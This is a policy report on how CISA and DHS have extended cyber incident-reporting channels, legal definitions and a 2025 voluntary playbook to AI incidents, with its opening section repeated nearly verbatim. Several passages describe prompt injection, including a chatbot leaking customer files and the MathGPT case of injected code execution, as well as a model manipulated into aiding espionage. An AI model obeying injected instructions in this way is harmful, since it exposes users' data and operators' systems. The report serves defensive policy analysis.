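# How CISA and DHS Have Positioned Cyber Channels for AI Incident Reporting

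## What CISA does, and how its 2023 roadmap treated AI as software to be secured

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) began work in 2003, after the September 11 attacks, and handles domestic dangers from terrorism to hurricanes. Its cyber agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), dates from 2018. CISA defends the computer networks of civilian federal agencies and helps private companies defend theirs. Much of its work is collecting reports of break-ins from some organizations and warning others. DHS and CISA have dealt with AI incidents mainly by extending these cyber channels to AI, and have built little that is new.

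### Orders for agencies, requests for companies

CISA can give orders to civilian federal agencies through binding operational directives. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* for federal information security describes each directive as "a compulsory direction to an agency" to protect its systems from a known or reasonably suspected threat. The same part of the law lets DHS use directives to set rules for how agencies report security incidents. In June 2026, CISA issued a directive on how fast agencies must repair software flaws, with three days for the worst ones (CISA, 2026). It could only encourage everyone else to follow the directive. "Our authorities only extend to the federal civilian executive branch," Chris Butera, the acting head of CISA's cybersecurity division, told reporters, according to AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*.

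CISA is mostly concerned with critical infrastructure, the 16 sectors, such as energy, finance and information technology, whose failure the government treats as a national danger. Private companies own much of this infrastructure, so federal plans often depend on companies' willingness to report cyber incidents quickly, even when a report may damage their reputation or bring legal trouble, as the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) explains. A 2022 statute known as CIRCIA requires CISA to write a rule that will make many of these companies report, but the duty does not begin until CISA finishes the rule.

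In the meantime, companies share information voluntarily through several bodies. An information sharing and analysis center, or ISAC, is a membership organization through which companies, usually in one sector, exchange warnings about threats. Visner (2026) told a House subcommittee on behalf of the Space ISAC that industry and academic members lead the center and pay for most of it, though it also has agreements with several US agencies. Some of an ISAC's daily work is routine. For example, within a week of DHS issuing guidance on AI in November 2024, *DHS Unveils Framework for the Safe and Secure Deployment of AI* (Zupan, 2024) summarized it for WaterISAC, the water sector's center. CISA itself runs the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), a partnership with companies and other governments. CISA also houses a national center, which the U.S. Code's *National cybersecurity and communications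 integration center* section makes a federal civilian "interface" for sharing information on cyber threats.

These arrangements depend on trust and staff time, and both have declined. In March 2025 DHS ended the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, which had given companies legal protection when they discussed weaknesses with officials in private. Afterwards industry leaders canceled meetings and refused to share the findings of a cyber working group, according to testimony by Montgomery (2026), a retired rear admiral at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. As of April 2026 DHS had not set up the promised replacement. Montgomery is a sharp critic of the cuts at CISA, and agency officials maintain that they can still do their job. But his testimony also cites CISA's own assessment, which found 40 percent of posts in key mission areas vacant.

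### Three kinds of AI incident and one legal definition

If a thief copies a language model from its developer's servers, that is an attack on an AI system. If a criminal gets a language model to write the code that locks a hospital's patient records, that is an attack using AI on an ordinary computer system. An AI safety incident is harm or near-harm from an AI system's own behavior, with no outside intruder. An example would be an AI system that sets chemical doses for a water utility, misreads the sensors and gets the dose wrong.

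Congress defined "incident" for CISA long before the agency had to sort cases like these. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024), section 650 of title 6, an incident is an event that puts an information system, or the integrity, confidentiality or availability of the information on it, in actual or imminent danger "without lawful authority". Integrity means that nobody has improperly altered or destroyed the information, confidentiality means that only people with permission can see it, and availability means that its users can get it when they need it.

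The stolen model meets the definition because someone with no right to the developer's confidential information now has it. The hospital's case also meets it because staff can no longer reach their records. Locked records are an incident whether a person or a model wrote the code that locked them. The hospital might not know that a model wrote it, and even if it did, it could describe everything the definition covers without mentioning AI.

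The water utility is much harder to fit. It installed the AI system itself and let it control the doses. The water could become unsafe while every file stays intact, private and accessible. The same difficulty arises without AI. In October 2025, what Montgomery called "a simple misconfiguration" at Amazon Web Services, the largest cloud provider, disrupted banks, airlines and phone companies, perhaps costing billions of dollars. Availability plainly suffered, but the fault lay in the company's handling of its own systems, and it is not obvious who acted "without lawful authority".

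Some cases are borderline. An AI agent with a valid password might delete a customer's database that nobody told it to touch, and lawyers could argue either way about whether it had the authority to do so. A user might also persuade a chatbot to ignore its safety rules and give dangerous advice. That user may have only broken the terms of service, and the U.S. Code excludes an action that "solely involves a violation of a consumer term of service" from its definition of a "cybersecurity threat."

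Title 44 of the U.S. Code gives federal agencies a broader definition of an incident, which also includes violations of law, security policies or procedures, and acceptable use policies. If an agency's AI assistant sent records somewhere the agency's policies forbid, that could well qualify, even if no intruder was involved. CISA can already give orders to the agencies covered by this definition, but it starts from the narrower one with companies, which it mostly has to ask for cooperation.

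### The 2023 roadmap

CISA published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence* in November 2023, two weeks after President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, an order on AI safety that gave DHS a number of tasks. The roadmap commits CISA to five "lines of effort" (CISA, 2023): using AI responsibly in its own work; assuring that AI systems are secure; protecting critical infrastructure from malicious use of AI; cooperating with other agencies, foreign partners and the public; and hiring and training people who understand AI. Incidents come up in four of the objectives under these lines of effort.

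Objective 1.4 concerns CISA's own use of AI. The agency undertook to build "incident response capabilities for AI usage, including remedy and redress procedures when necessary", and to keep evaluating the models it used. Redress is for people whom a system has treated wrongly, so CISA appears to have been preparing for something close to an AI safety incident, but only in its own use of AI.

Objective 2.5 addressed flaws in other people's AI systems. Ordinary software has an established process for handling flaws, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the maker privately, sometimes through a go-between such as CISA, and the public learns of it once a fix is ready or a reasonable time has passed. CISA planned to run one AI vulnerability through this process as an operational test, and to add suitable AI flaws to the National Vulnerability Database,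 the government's public catalog of software weaknesses. It wanted outsiders to understand how AI flaws "fit into the existing" process. The U.S. Code defines a vulnerability as any attribute of hardware, software or procedure that could help somebody defeat a security control, so one can exist before any incident occurs. The definition would cover a model that hostile text can trick into leaking files, but not one that is merely bad at chemistry, however much harm its mistakes did.

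Under Objective 3.1, CISA would create the roadmap's one new body, JCDC.AI, a group within the JCDC that would work on "threats, vulnerabilities, and mitigations affecting AI systems" and perhaps plan jointly with AI providers and infrastructure operators. (JCDC.AI later produced a playbook on sharing information about AI cyber incidents.) CISA would also keep taking advice from an AI working group that the information technology industry's coordinating council had set up in March 2023. Under Objective 3.2, the agency would use JCDC.AI and its other partnerships to share information about "AI-driven threats", meaning attacks that use AI.

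Objectives 3.1 and 3.2 covered attacks on AI systems and attacks using them, but neither gave companies a new place to send a report. In the roadmap, CISA did not create a form for AI incidents, set a threshold for reporting them or name an office to receive the reports. It also did not plan to count the incidents. CISA proposed measuring the success of the line of effort that contained JCDC.AI by the "number of publications and engagements" that raised awareness of AI risks.

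### Is AI just more software?

In the roadmap's introduction, CISA acknowledged that AI systems may differ from older software but said that "fundamental security practices still apply", so it would build on its existing cybersecurity programs. Earlier generations of software makers had shipped insecure products and left customers to deal with the problems, and CISA thought AI companies were likely to do the same unless they made their products "secure by design".

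Treating AI as software to be secured has practical advantages. A language model is a set of files on a server, and a thief can reach it with a stolen password or through an unpatched machine, just as he could reach payroll records. CISA staff who know how to respond to a payroll theft already know most of what they need to respond to the theft of a model. A company in the middle of a break-in may not know for days whether AI was involved, so it is better off with one number to call than with two. A new channel would also have to earn companies' trust from scratch, which took the existing channels many years.

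Some AI flaws do not behave like ordinary software bugs. Programmers can usually trace a bug to some piece of code and patch it. If a chatbot follows hostile instructions hidden in a web page, there may be no faulty line to rewrite. Its developers can retrain it or filter what it reads, and the attack will then succeed less often, perhaps much less often, but nobody can promise that it will never succeed again. A catalog that lists which version is broken and which is fixed can record such a flaw, but not very informatively. I think this is a real difficulty, though not a fatal one, and a trial run like the one in Objective 2.5 was a sensible way to find out how bad it was.

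## What CISA does, and how its 2023 roadmap treated AI as software to be secured

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) began work in 2003, after the September 11 attacks, and handles domestic threats from terrorism to hurricanes. Its cyber agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), was created in 2018. CISA defends the computer networks of civilian federal agencies and helps private companies defend theirs. Much of its work is collecting reports of break-ins from some organizations and warning others. DHS and CISA have dealt with AI incidents mainly by extending these channels for reports and warnings to AI, and have built little that is new.

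### Orders for agencies, requests for companies

CISA can give orders to civilian federal agencies through binding operational directives. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* for federal information security describes such a directive as "a compulsory direction to an agency" to protect its systems from a known or reasonably suspected threat. The same part of the law lets DHS use directives to set rules for how agencies report security incidents. In June 2026, CISA (2026) issued a directive on how fast agencies must repair software flaws, with three days for the worst ones. CISA could only encourage everyone else to follow it. "Our authorities only extend to the federal civilian executive branch," Chris Butera, the acting head of CISA's cybersecurity division, told reporters, according to AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*.

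CISA is mostly concerned with critical infrastructure, the 16 sectors, such as energy, finance and information technology, whose failure the government treats as a national danger. Private companies own much of this infrastructure. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), federal plans therefore often depend on whether companies are willing to report cyber incidents quickly, even when a report may damage their reputation or bring legal trouble. A 2022 statute known as CIRCIA requires CISA to write a rule that will make reporting mandatory for many of these companies, but the duty does not begin until CISA finishes the rule.

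In the meantime, companies share information voluntarily through several bodies. An information sharing and analysis center, or ISAC, is a membership organization through which companies, usually in one sector, exchange warnings about threats. Visner (2026), testifying for the Space ISAC before a House subcommittee, said that industry and academic members lead it and provide most of its funding, though it also has agreements with several US agencies. ISACs also pass on government guidance. Within a week of DHS issuing guidance on AI in November 2024, Zupan (2024) summarized it for WaterISAC, the water sector's center, in *DHS Unveils Framework for the Safe and Secure Deployment of AI*. CISA itself runs the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), a partnership with companies and other governments. It also houses a national center that Congress made a federal civilian "interface" for sharing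 information on cyber threats, under the U.S. Code's *National cybersecurity and communications integration center* section.

These arrangements depend on trust and staff time, and both have become scarcer. In March 2025 DHS ended the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, which had given companies legal protection when they discussed weaknesses with officials in private. Afterwards industry leaders canceled meetings and refused to share the findings of a cyber working group, according to Montgomery (2026), a retired rear admiral at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. As of April 2026 DHS had not set up the planned replacement. Montgomery is a sharp critic of the cuts at CISA, and agency officials maintain that they can still do their job. But according to CISA's own assessment, cited in the testimony, 40 percent of posts in key mission areas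 were vacant.

### Three kinds of AI incident and one legal definition

Stealing a copy of a language model from its developer's servers is an attack on an AI system. Getting a language model to write the code that locks a hospital's patient records is an attack using AI, and its target is an ordinary computer system. An AI safety incident is harm or near-harm from an AI system's own behavior, with no outside intruder. An example would be an AI system that sets chemical doses at a water utility, misreads the sensors and gets the dose wrong.

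Congress defined "incident" for CISA in terms of computer security. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024), at section 650 of title 6, an incident is an event that, "without lawful authority", harms or is about to harm an information system or the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the information on it. Confidentiality means only people with permission can see the information, integrity means nobody has improperly altered or destroyed it, and availability means users can access it when they need it.

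The stolen model fits the definition because someone with no right to the developer's information has breached its confidentiality. The hospital's case also fits, since its staff can no longer reach their records. But locked records are an incident whether a person or a model wrote the code that locked them. The hospital may not know that AI was involved, and even if it does, it could describe everything the definition covers without mentioning AI.

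The water utility is much harder to fit. It installed the AI system itself and gave it control of the doses, and the water may go bad while every file remains intact, private and accessible. The same difficulty arises in a failure that didn't involve AI. In October 2025, what Montgomery called "a simple misconfiguration" at Amazon Web Services, the cloud provider, disrupted banks, airlines and phone companies, perhaps at a cost of billions of dollars. Availability clearly suffered, but the fault lay in how the company handled its own systems, and it is not obvious who acted "without lawful authority".

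Some cases are borderline. If an AI agent with a valid password deleted a customer's database that nobody had told it to touch, a lawyer could argue either way about whether it had authority to do so. A user might also persuade a chatbot to ignore its safety rules and give dangerous advice. The U.S. Code excludes an action that "solely involves a violation of a consumer term of service" from its definition of a "cybersecurity threat," and the user may have done nothing more than break those terms.

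Federal agencies work under a broader definition in title 44 of the U.S. Code, which also counts violations of law, security policies or procedures, and acceptable use policies as incidents. If an agency's AI assistant sent records somewhere the agency's policies forbid, that could well qualify, even without an intruder. The broader definition therefore covers agencies, which CISA can already give orders to, while CISA starts from the narrower one with companies, where it mostly has to ask.

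### The 2023 roadmap

CISA published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence* in November 2023, two weeks after President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a broad order on AI safety that gave DHS several tasks. The roadmap commits CISA to five "lines of effort" (CISA, 2023): using AI responsibly in its own work; helping others adopt secure AI systems; protecting critical infrastructure from malicious use of AI; cooperating with other agencies, foreign partners and the public; and hiring and training people who understand AI. Four of the objectives under these lines of effort relate to incidents.

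Objective 1.4 concerns CISA's own use of AI. The agency committed to building "incident response capabilities for AI usage, including remedy and redress procedures when necessary", and to continuing to evaluate its models. The word "redress" suggests that CISA had in mind people whom its software might treat wrongly. On that reading, it was preparing for something close to an AI safety incident, though only in its own use of AI.

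Objective 2.5 addressed flaws in other people's AI systems. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the settled routine for ordinary software, a researcher who finds a flaw tells the maker privately, sometimes through a go-between such as CISA, and the public learns of it once a fix is ready or a reasonable time has passed. CISA planned to run an AI vulnerability through this process as an operational test, and to add suitable AI flaws to the National Vulnerability Database, the government's public catalog of software weaknesses. A vulnerability can exist before any incident occurs. The U.S. Code defines it as any attribute of hardware, software, process or procedure that could help somebody defeat a security control. That definition covers a model that hostile text can trick into leaking files, but not one that is merely bad at chemistry, however much harm its mistakes do.

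Objective 3.1 called for CISA to create JCDC.AI, an effort within the JCDC, to work on "threats, vulnerabilities, and mitigations affecting AI systems" and possibly plan jointly with AI providers and infrastructure operators. CISA would also keep taking advice from an AI working group that the information technology industry's coordinating council had set up in March 2023. Under Objective 3.2, CISA would use JCDC.AI and its other partnerships to share information about "AI-driven threats", meaning attacks that use AI. JCDC.AI later produced a playbook on sharing information about AI cyber incidents.

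Objectives 3.1 and 3.2 together covered attacks on AI systems and attacks using AI, but neither gave companies a separate place to report an AI incident. The roadmap did not create a reporting form, set a reporting threshold or name an office to receive such reports. CISA also did not plan to count them. It proposed to measure the success of the line of effort that contained JCDC.AI by the "number of publications and engagements" that raised awareness of AI risks.

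### Is AI just more software?

In the roadmap's introduction, CISA acknowledged that AI systems may differ from older software but said that "fundamental security practices still apply", so it would build on its existing cybersecurity programs. It saw AI repeating a problem with earlier software, whose makers had shipped insecure products and left customers to secure them. CISA wanted AI companies to make their products "secure by design" instead.

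Treating AI as software to be secured has much to recommend it. A language model is a set of files on a server, and a thief can steal it with a stolen password or through an unpatched machine, much like payroll data. People who know how to respond to payroll theft already know much of what they need to respond to model theft. A company in the middle of a break-in may also not know for days whether AI was involved, so it is better off with one number to call than two.

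Some flaws in AI systems do not behave like ordinary bugs, which programmers can usually trace to a piece of code and patch. If a chatbot follows hostile instructions hidden in a web page, there may be no faulty line to rewrite. Its developers can retrain it or filter what it reads, which will make the attack succeed less often, perhaps much less often, but they can rarely promise that it will never succeed again. A catalog that tells users which version is broken and which is fixed can record such a flaw, though not very informatively. This problem probably does not make the catalog unworkable, and a trial run like the one in Objective 2.5 was a sensible way to find out how serious it was.

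AI safety incidents can occur even when a system is secure, because security measures don't stop the system itself from making harmful decisions. CISA recognized this. Its roadmap's glossary warned that AI and security specialists use the same words with "different and incompatible meanings", and adopted both sets of meanings. "Assurance", for instance, covered whether a system's results are valid, ethical and fair as well as whether its defenses hold. The definition of red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its faults, came from the executive order and included "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors". CISA therefore had the vocabulary to describe AI safety incidents in 2023, but no arrangement for companies to report them to it.

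### What DHS asked companies to report in 2024

DHS went further in November 2024 with a voluntary framework that sets out responsibilities for the use of AI in critical infrastructure. The department's AI Safety and Security Board helped write it. The board was created under Executive Order 14110 and consisted of company chiefs, officials and civil society figures. At its first meeting that May, members had already complained of a reluctance to share information within industries, according to Biometric Update's *DHS releases framework for the use of AI in critical infrastructure*.

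The framework uses three categories of risk: attacks using AI, attacks targeting AI systems, and "design and implementation failures". The last category is close to the idea of an AI safety incident. *Setting the Standard*, a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie, mentions two cases DHS had in mind that need not involve a hacker: AI systems that fail in energy or water utilities, and errors in AI-enabled sensors that cut people off from essential services.

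DHS then asked different things of different companies:

| Who | What to report or share | With whom |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud and computing providers | Vulnerabilities; suspicious or harmful activity | Standard disclosure processes for vulnerabilities; for harmful activity, pathways worked out with customers, and existing channels such as ISACs |
| AI developers | Vulnerabilities and risks they identify; information about their systems | Their own vulnerability-reporting processes; customers and the public |
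| Infrastructure owners and operators | Data on how AI systems perform in use | AI developers and researchers |

The advice to use ISACs appears in a summary by the law firm Alston & Bird. DHS's own announcement, reprinted in Intelligence Community News' *DHS releases secure AI for critical infrastructure framework*, names the recipients of the performance data. Neither law firm lists reporting to CISA among the recommendations for companies. The closest thing to a channel for AI safety incidents was the operators' performance data. Under this advice, the water utility with the bad doses would tell the company that made the system, and perhaps some researchers, but a neighboring utility with the same system might never hear of it. DHS seems to have known that the reporting arrangements were unfinished, since it recommended that future laws "clarify incident reporting processes", according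 to Federal News Network's *DHS unveils ‘practical’ AI responsibilities for critical infrastructure*.

Alejandro Mayorkas, then the Secretary of Homeland Security, predicted that the framework "will endure", but the Trump administration removed its foundations in early 2025. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January. Hogan Lovells' *CISA reevaluating its critical infrastructure public-private partnership* reports that in March the new secretary, Kristi Noem, ordered an end to the AI Safety and Security Board. The same order ended the advisory council that had provided legal protection for meetings between officials and industry's coordinating councils, including the one whose AI working group CISA had counted on in Objective 3.1. The roadmap covered only 2023 and 2024 in any case, and CISA now marks every page of it "ARCHIVE".

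## The January 2025 playbook for sharing AI cyber incidents voluntarily

JCDC.AI, the group CISA promised in its 2023 roadmap, published its main work, the AI playbook, on January 14, 2025, six days before the Biden administration left office. The playbook is a voluntary guide for companies that develop, provide or use AI. It covers what they should tell CISA about an AI cyber incident and what CISA may do with the information.

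### Two exercises and a definition

CISA developed the playbook through two tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through how they would respond to an invented emergency. Microsoft hosted the first in June 2024, and Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, hosted the second in September. About 150 AI specialists from government, industry and international partners took part, according to CISA's press release. The playbook's partners included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, so some of the companies most likely to have incidents to report helped shape it.

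The exercises had a wider aim than the finished playbook. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the agency wanted to capture information "beyond conventional cybersecurity incidents". It used the second exercise to test a draft, then called the "AI Security Incident Collaboration Playbook", with AI companies and infrastructure operators. By publication, "Security" in the title had become "Cybersecurity". The change may have been only editorial, but the narrower word fits the contents better.

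The playbook defines an AI cybersecurity incident as an event that jeopardizes, without lawful authority, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, of another system that the AI system enables or creates, or of information stored on any of them. CISA adapted this from Congress's definition of an incident, changing only the list of what can be harmed. The definition clearly covers the theft of a model, but it probably doesn't cover a criminal locking a hospital's records with model-written code, unless the hospital's own systems depend on AI. This is because the definition is based on the target of the attack, not the attacker's tools.

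An AI developer may have the best evidence of an attack on somebody else. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had manipulated its model into doing 80 to 90 percent of the work in an espionage campaign. Anthropic found the campaign through its own monitoring, according to *America's AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS. The playbook allows for such warnings because it asks partners to share malicious activity and trends routinely, whether or not they have had an incident themselves.

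CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025) does not cover AI safety incidents. A disclaimer in its fact sheet excludes "risks to human life, health, property, or the environment" and tells companies to handle them under their own procedures. It also excludes fairness and ethics. The disclaimer makes every action in the playbook voluntary and leaves companies' existing legal duties unchanged.

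### One report from start to finish

Suppose someone types hostile instructions into a company's customer-service chatbot and gets it to hand over other customers' files. The company can email the JCDC, whether or not it is a partner, or use CISA's web form for all cyber incidents. CISA (2024) had moved that form to a new portal a few months before the playbook came out. In *CISA launches portal to simplify cyber incident reporting*, Poremba reports that, according to a CISA spokesperson, the form asked for the affected organization, a contact, a description of the incident, technical indications and the steps taken so far. Organizations had to put facts about the model in the free-text boxes. CISA asks JCDC partners who use the form to email a JCDC representative as well.

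Before sending anything, the company works through a short checklist on how the information should be handled. It chooses a marking under the Traffic Light Protocol, a labeling system common in cybersecurity. Red limits information to the people who receive it directly, amber to their organizations and usually those organizations' clients, and green to the wider security community, while clear sets no limit. The company can also ask CISA to pass the information on without naming the source, which may matter a good deal to a business whose customers don't yet know about the leak.

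The playbook's second, much longer checklist covers the content of the report and adds several items to the ordinary form. These include the model's name, version, architecture and source, anything known about its training data, the agent or "copilot" products in use, and the external systems the model could reach directly. For our chatbot, the last item may be the most useful, because CISA can learn from it whether the attacker could have moved from customer files to, say, the payment system. The checklist also includes the hostile prompt and the response that shows it worked.

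Other developers can try a reported prompt on their own models, much as network defenders can block an internet address that a victim has reported. But an attacker can reword a prompt in seconds, so the exact text may not stay useful for long. The checklist partly addresses this by also including the type of attack, described if possible in the terms of ATLAS, a public catalog of techniques for attacking AI systems. ATLAS comes from MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government.

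Most of the questions presuppose an attacker. The company has to say how the attacker got in, what tools they used and whether anyone recognizes the attacker. To state its confidence, it chooses between confirmed malicious activity and unconfirmed, "suspicious" activity, with no option for a system that malfunctioned without being attacked.

The playbook includes a completed checklist for a real incident from January 2023. MathGPT was a public web app that used OpenAI's GPT-3 to turn users' math questions into computer code, which the app then ran. One user found that by typing instructions instead of a question, he could make the app run code of his choosing. This gave him the secret key the app used to pay for GPT-3, and he could also make the app hang. He told the developers, who blocked some prompts and replaced the key. The incident did little harm, but it suits the checklist well because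 the prompt, the model and the system the model could reach were all known.

Even so, some fields in the example read "Unknown/Not Willing to Share". CISA evidently expected gaps, and in the fact sheet it welcomes reports that don't meet every point on the list. This is sensible for a voluntary scheme, because a company that had to answer every question might well not report at all. But two reports of the same attack may have few answered questions in common, which makes it harder for an analyst to connect them.

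Once a report arrives, CISA combines it with other information, checks it, removes details that would identify the victim, and adds what CISA and its partners already know about the attacker or the technique. It can then warn other likely victims, publish advice, share ways of detecting the attack, or work with companies to disrupt the attacker's servers. The fact sheet sets no deadlines for these steps.

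For a serious threat, CISA may take several of these steps at once with many partners, which it calls enhanced coordination. The playbook's example is a December 2022 attack on PyTorch, a free software library that many AI developers use to build models. The attacker put a malicious package on a public download site under the same name as a component that PyTorch needed. Some developers who installed a test version over the holidays got the malicious package, which copied files from their machines. No victim could have dealt with this alone, because the library's maintainers, the download site and the affected developers all had to act, and most of the developers first had to learn that they were affected.

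### What the 2015 law protects

A company that sends CISA a frank account of a break-in may worry that a customer, competitor or regulator will use it against the company. Congress addressed this concern in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Under the act, companies can share information without giving up legal privilege, the information is exempt from public-records requests, and regulators may not use it for enforcement. Companies that share with each other are protected from antitrust suits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). Companies must remove personal information before sharing. The act also protects against liability for information shared through a DHS-run process, according to CISA's fact sheet.

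These protections apply only to a "cyber threat indicator" or a "defensive measure". Under the U.S. Code, an indicator is information needed to describe or identify a threat, such as a method of getting past a security control, a flaw that allows it, or the harm an incident caused. A defensive measure detects, prevents or reduces a threat. The fact sheet says AI information is protected "to the extent" that it meets one of these definitions.

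In an ordinary model theft, the stolen password, the thief's internet address and the fix are the sort of information Congress meant the law to cover. A hostile prompt that gets a chatbot to leak files probably counts as a method of getting past a security control. But if a prompt only makes the chatbot give dangerous advice, the company would have to argue that the chatbot's safety training is a security control, and a cautious lawyer might not rely on that argument. The checklist also asks for details such as the model's architecture, which may not be necessary to describe the threat, so a company that completed it could send CISA more than the law clearly protects.

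Distillation, in which a competitor sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers, is another case the law may not cover. The competitor may be a paying customer who hasn't broken into anything, and the law's definition of a threat excludes acts that only violate a consumer's terms of service. It is unclear whether that exception applies to business accounts, and companies would rather not settle the question in court. CNAS wants Congress to protect companies that share signs of distillation, such as unusual patterns of queries.

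CNAS argues that uncertainty about which AI issues the law covers discourages companies from sharing information. It notes that DHS updated its guidance on the law in November 2025 without mentioning AI. In November 2026, the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reported a similar concern from experts. They said uncertainty about liability is a key reason companies are reluctant to share information about AI tools, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).

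Michael Daniel, who co-wrote the CNAS article and runs the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which security companies exchange threat data, takes a milder view in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). He said he could make a good argument that the existing definitions cover "a lot of what we need for AI", but he would like Congress to add things like distillation. That seems about right. The law's gaps are at the edges of AI security, and most attacks on AI systems would leave some evidence that a company could share safely.

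The 2015 law would probably not protect a water utility's report that its AI system got a chemical dose wrong, because with no attacker there is no threat to describe. The Congressional Research Service also points out that the law's definitions don't explicitly include the control systems that run physical equipment, which is a difficulty for utilities even when there is an attack.

### A law that keeps expiring

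Congress passed the law for ten years, and since those ran out it has renewed it for a few months at a time:

| Expiry | Gap in protection | Renewed until |
|---|---|---|
| September 30, 2025 | About six weeks, to November 12 | January 30, 2026 |
| January 30, 2026 | Three days, to February 3 | September 30, 2026 |
| September 30, 2026 | None | December 11, 2026 |

Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* describes the February renewal as retroactive to the original expiry. If so, companies that shared during the gaps were eventually protected, but they couldn't have counted on that when they shared.

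The main obstacle to a longer renewal is Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the law. He wants any long-term extension to bar federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. The committee's senior Democrat, Gary Peters, has proposed renewing the law unchanged through fiscal 2035. *AI threats create 'urgent' need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* (Geller, 2026) reports that about three dozen business groups asked for another ten years in November 2026. They hoped to get the extension through the annual defense bill, and the House version already included one through 2035. As of late November, the Senate had not agreed and the December 11 deadline had not changed.

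CNAS quotes a legislative staffer who predicted that a lapse in the law would cut the flow of threat information by "maybe" 80 to 90 percent. Yet Daniel told Roll Call in October 2026 that he had not seen "too much change", though he thought the law's uncertain status might have put off organizations that were new to sharing. Daniel wants the law renewed, which makes his report of little change somewhat more credible. However, his members are security companies with long practice in sharing, while many AI developers are the kind of newcomers he was worried about. The evidence doesn't support claims that sharing has collapsed, but we can infer little from it about AI companies.

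### A new form and a smaller agency

CISA replaced its general incident form on November 9, 2026. Filers now indicate whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider. The form describes attackers' behavior using terms from ATT&CK, MITRE's catalog of techniques for attacking ordinary computer systems. Consistent answers should help analysts notice when attacks on different organizations belong to one campaign. According to *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* (Pogorelec, 2026), filing takes about 30 minutes and doesn't require an account. CISA still accepts reports by email.

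Neither Pogorelec nor Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, mentions a question about AI on the form. If there is none, the company with the leaking chatbot has to choose the nearest category. "Social engineering" doesn't fit, because the attacker tricked a model rather than a person. "Hacking techniques" would fit, but an analyst looking for every attack on a chatbot would have to read the descriptions one by one. CISA could easily add one or two questions from the playbook's checklist to the form, where they would reach many companies that have never heard of JCDC.AI.

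One advantage of the new form for nervous companies is that CISA can protect their submissions from disclosure under its program for critical infrastructure information, Mascellino notes. That program is authorized by a different statute, so it continues when the 2015 law lapses. Only federal civilian agencies have to report for now, because the rule that would require companies to report is still at the White House.

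CISA also has fewer people to read the reports. It lost about a third of its workforce after the beginning of 2025, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*, and the White House then proposed cutting up to $707 million and 766 more jobs. CISA's chief AI officer left in 2025 and had not been replaced when Axios published. The agency was also not among the first to get access to Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability. CISA's acting director has since told staff that the agency plans to hire more than 300 people for critical roles.

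These losses affect the playbook directly, because CISA can receive a report automatically but needs analysts to check and enrich it, and someone who knows enough about language models to tell a new kind of attack from an old one. One industry source told Axios that the cuts had made it harder for companies to know whom to share threat intelligence with. Daniel has noticed fewer alerts from CISA and blames a shortage of staff and money. Alerts are much of what companies get in return for reporting, so fewer alerts may lead to fewer reports. Some experts doubted CISA's effectiveness even before the cuts.

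It is hard to tell whether any companies use the playbook. CISA promised in January 2025 to update it regularly, but does not appear to have issued a second edition. It also does not seem to have published a count of the AI incidents that companies have shared. The 2023 roadmap proposed measuring this work by the number of publications and engagements, so releasing the playbook counted as a success whether or not companies used it.

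### Safety incidents and CISA's mandate

One criticism of CISA's playbook is that it excludes safety incidents. Two months before it appeared, DHS had listed "design and implementation failures" among the risks of AI in critical infrastructure. By then CISA had already brought AI developers and infrastructure operators together for its exercises. They were the people who would most need to know if an AI system in a water plant was misreading its sensors, yet the playbook left those failures out.

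The line is also hard to draw in practice. CISA acknowledges in its fact sheet that the root causes of security problems in AI systems are hard to find, so it asks partners to share "early and often". A utility that sees strange chemical doses can't know on the first day whether someone has tampered with the system, and it could properly report suspicious activity. If it finds a week later that nobody broke in, the incident drops out of the playbook's scope, even though a neighboring utility with the same product is in as much danger as before.

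The reply is that CISA's job is cybersecurity, and that Congress defined incidents for the agency and wrote the 2015 law with that job in mind. A company that reported a harmful malfunction would be giving the government evidence of its own mistake, quite possibly without protection from lawsuits, and CISA could not change that by writing a voluntary guide. CISA's analysts know about intrusions but have no special knowledge of water chemistry or medicine. This is also not a good time to add to their work. James Lewis, a former US cyber diplomat, told Axios that a secondary role for CISA "with a focus on cybersecurity" was probably the best anyone could now expect.

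This is a good reason for CISA not to become the national office for every kind of AI harm, but a weaker reason for the playbook to only refer companies back to their own procedures. CISA could have named the agencies that take safety reports in each sector and explained what a company should do when a suspected attack turns out to be a malfunction.

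## The mandatory reporting rule under CIRCIA and its delays

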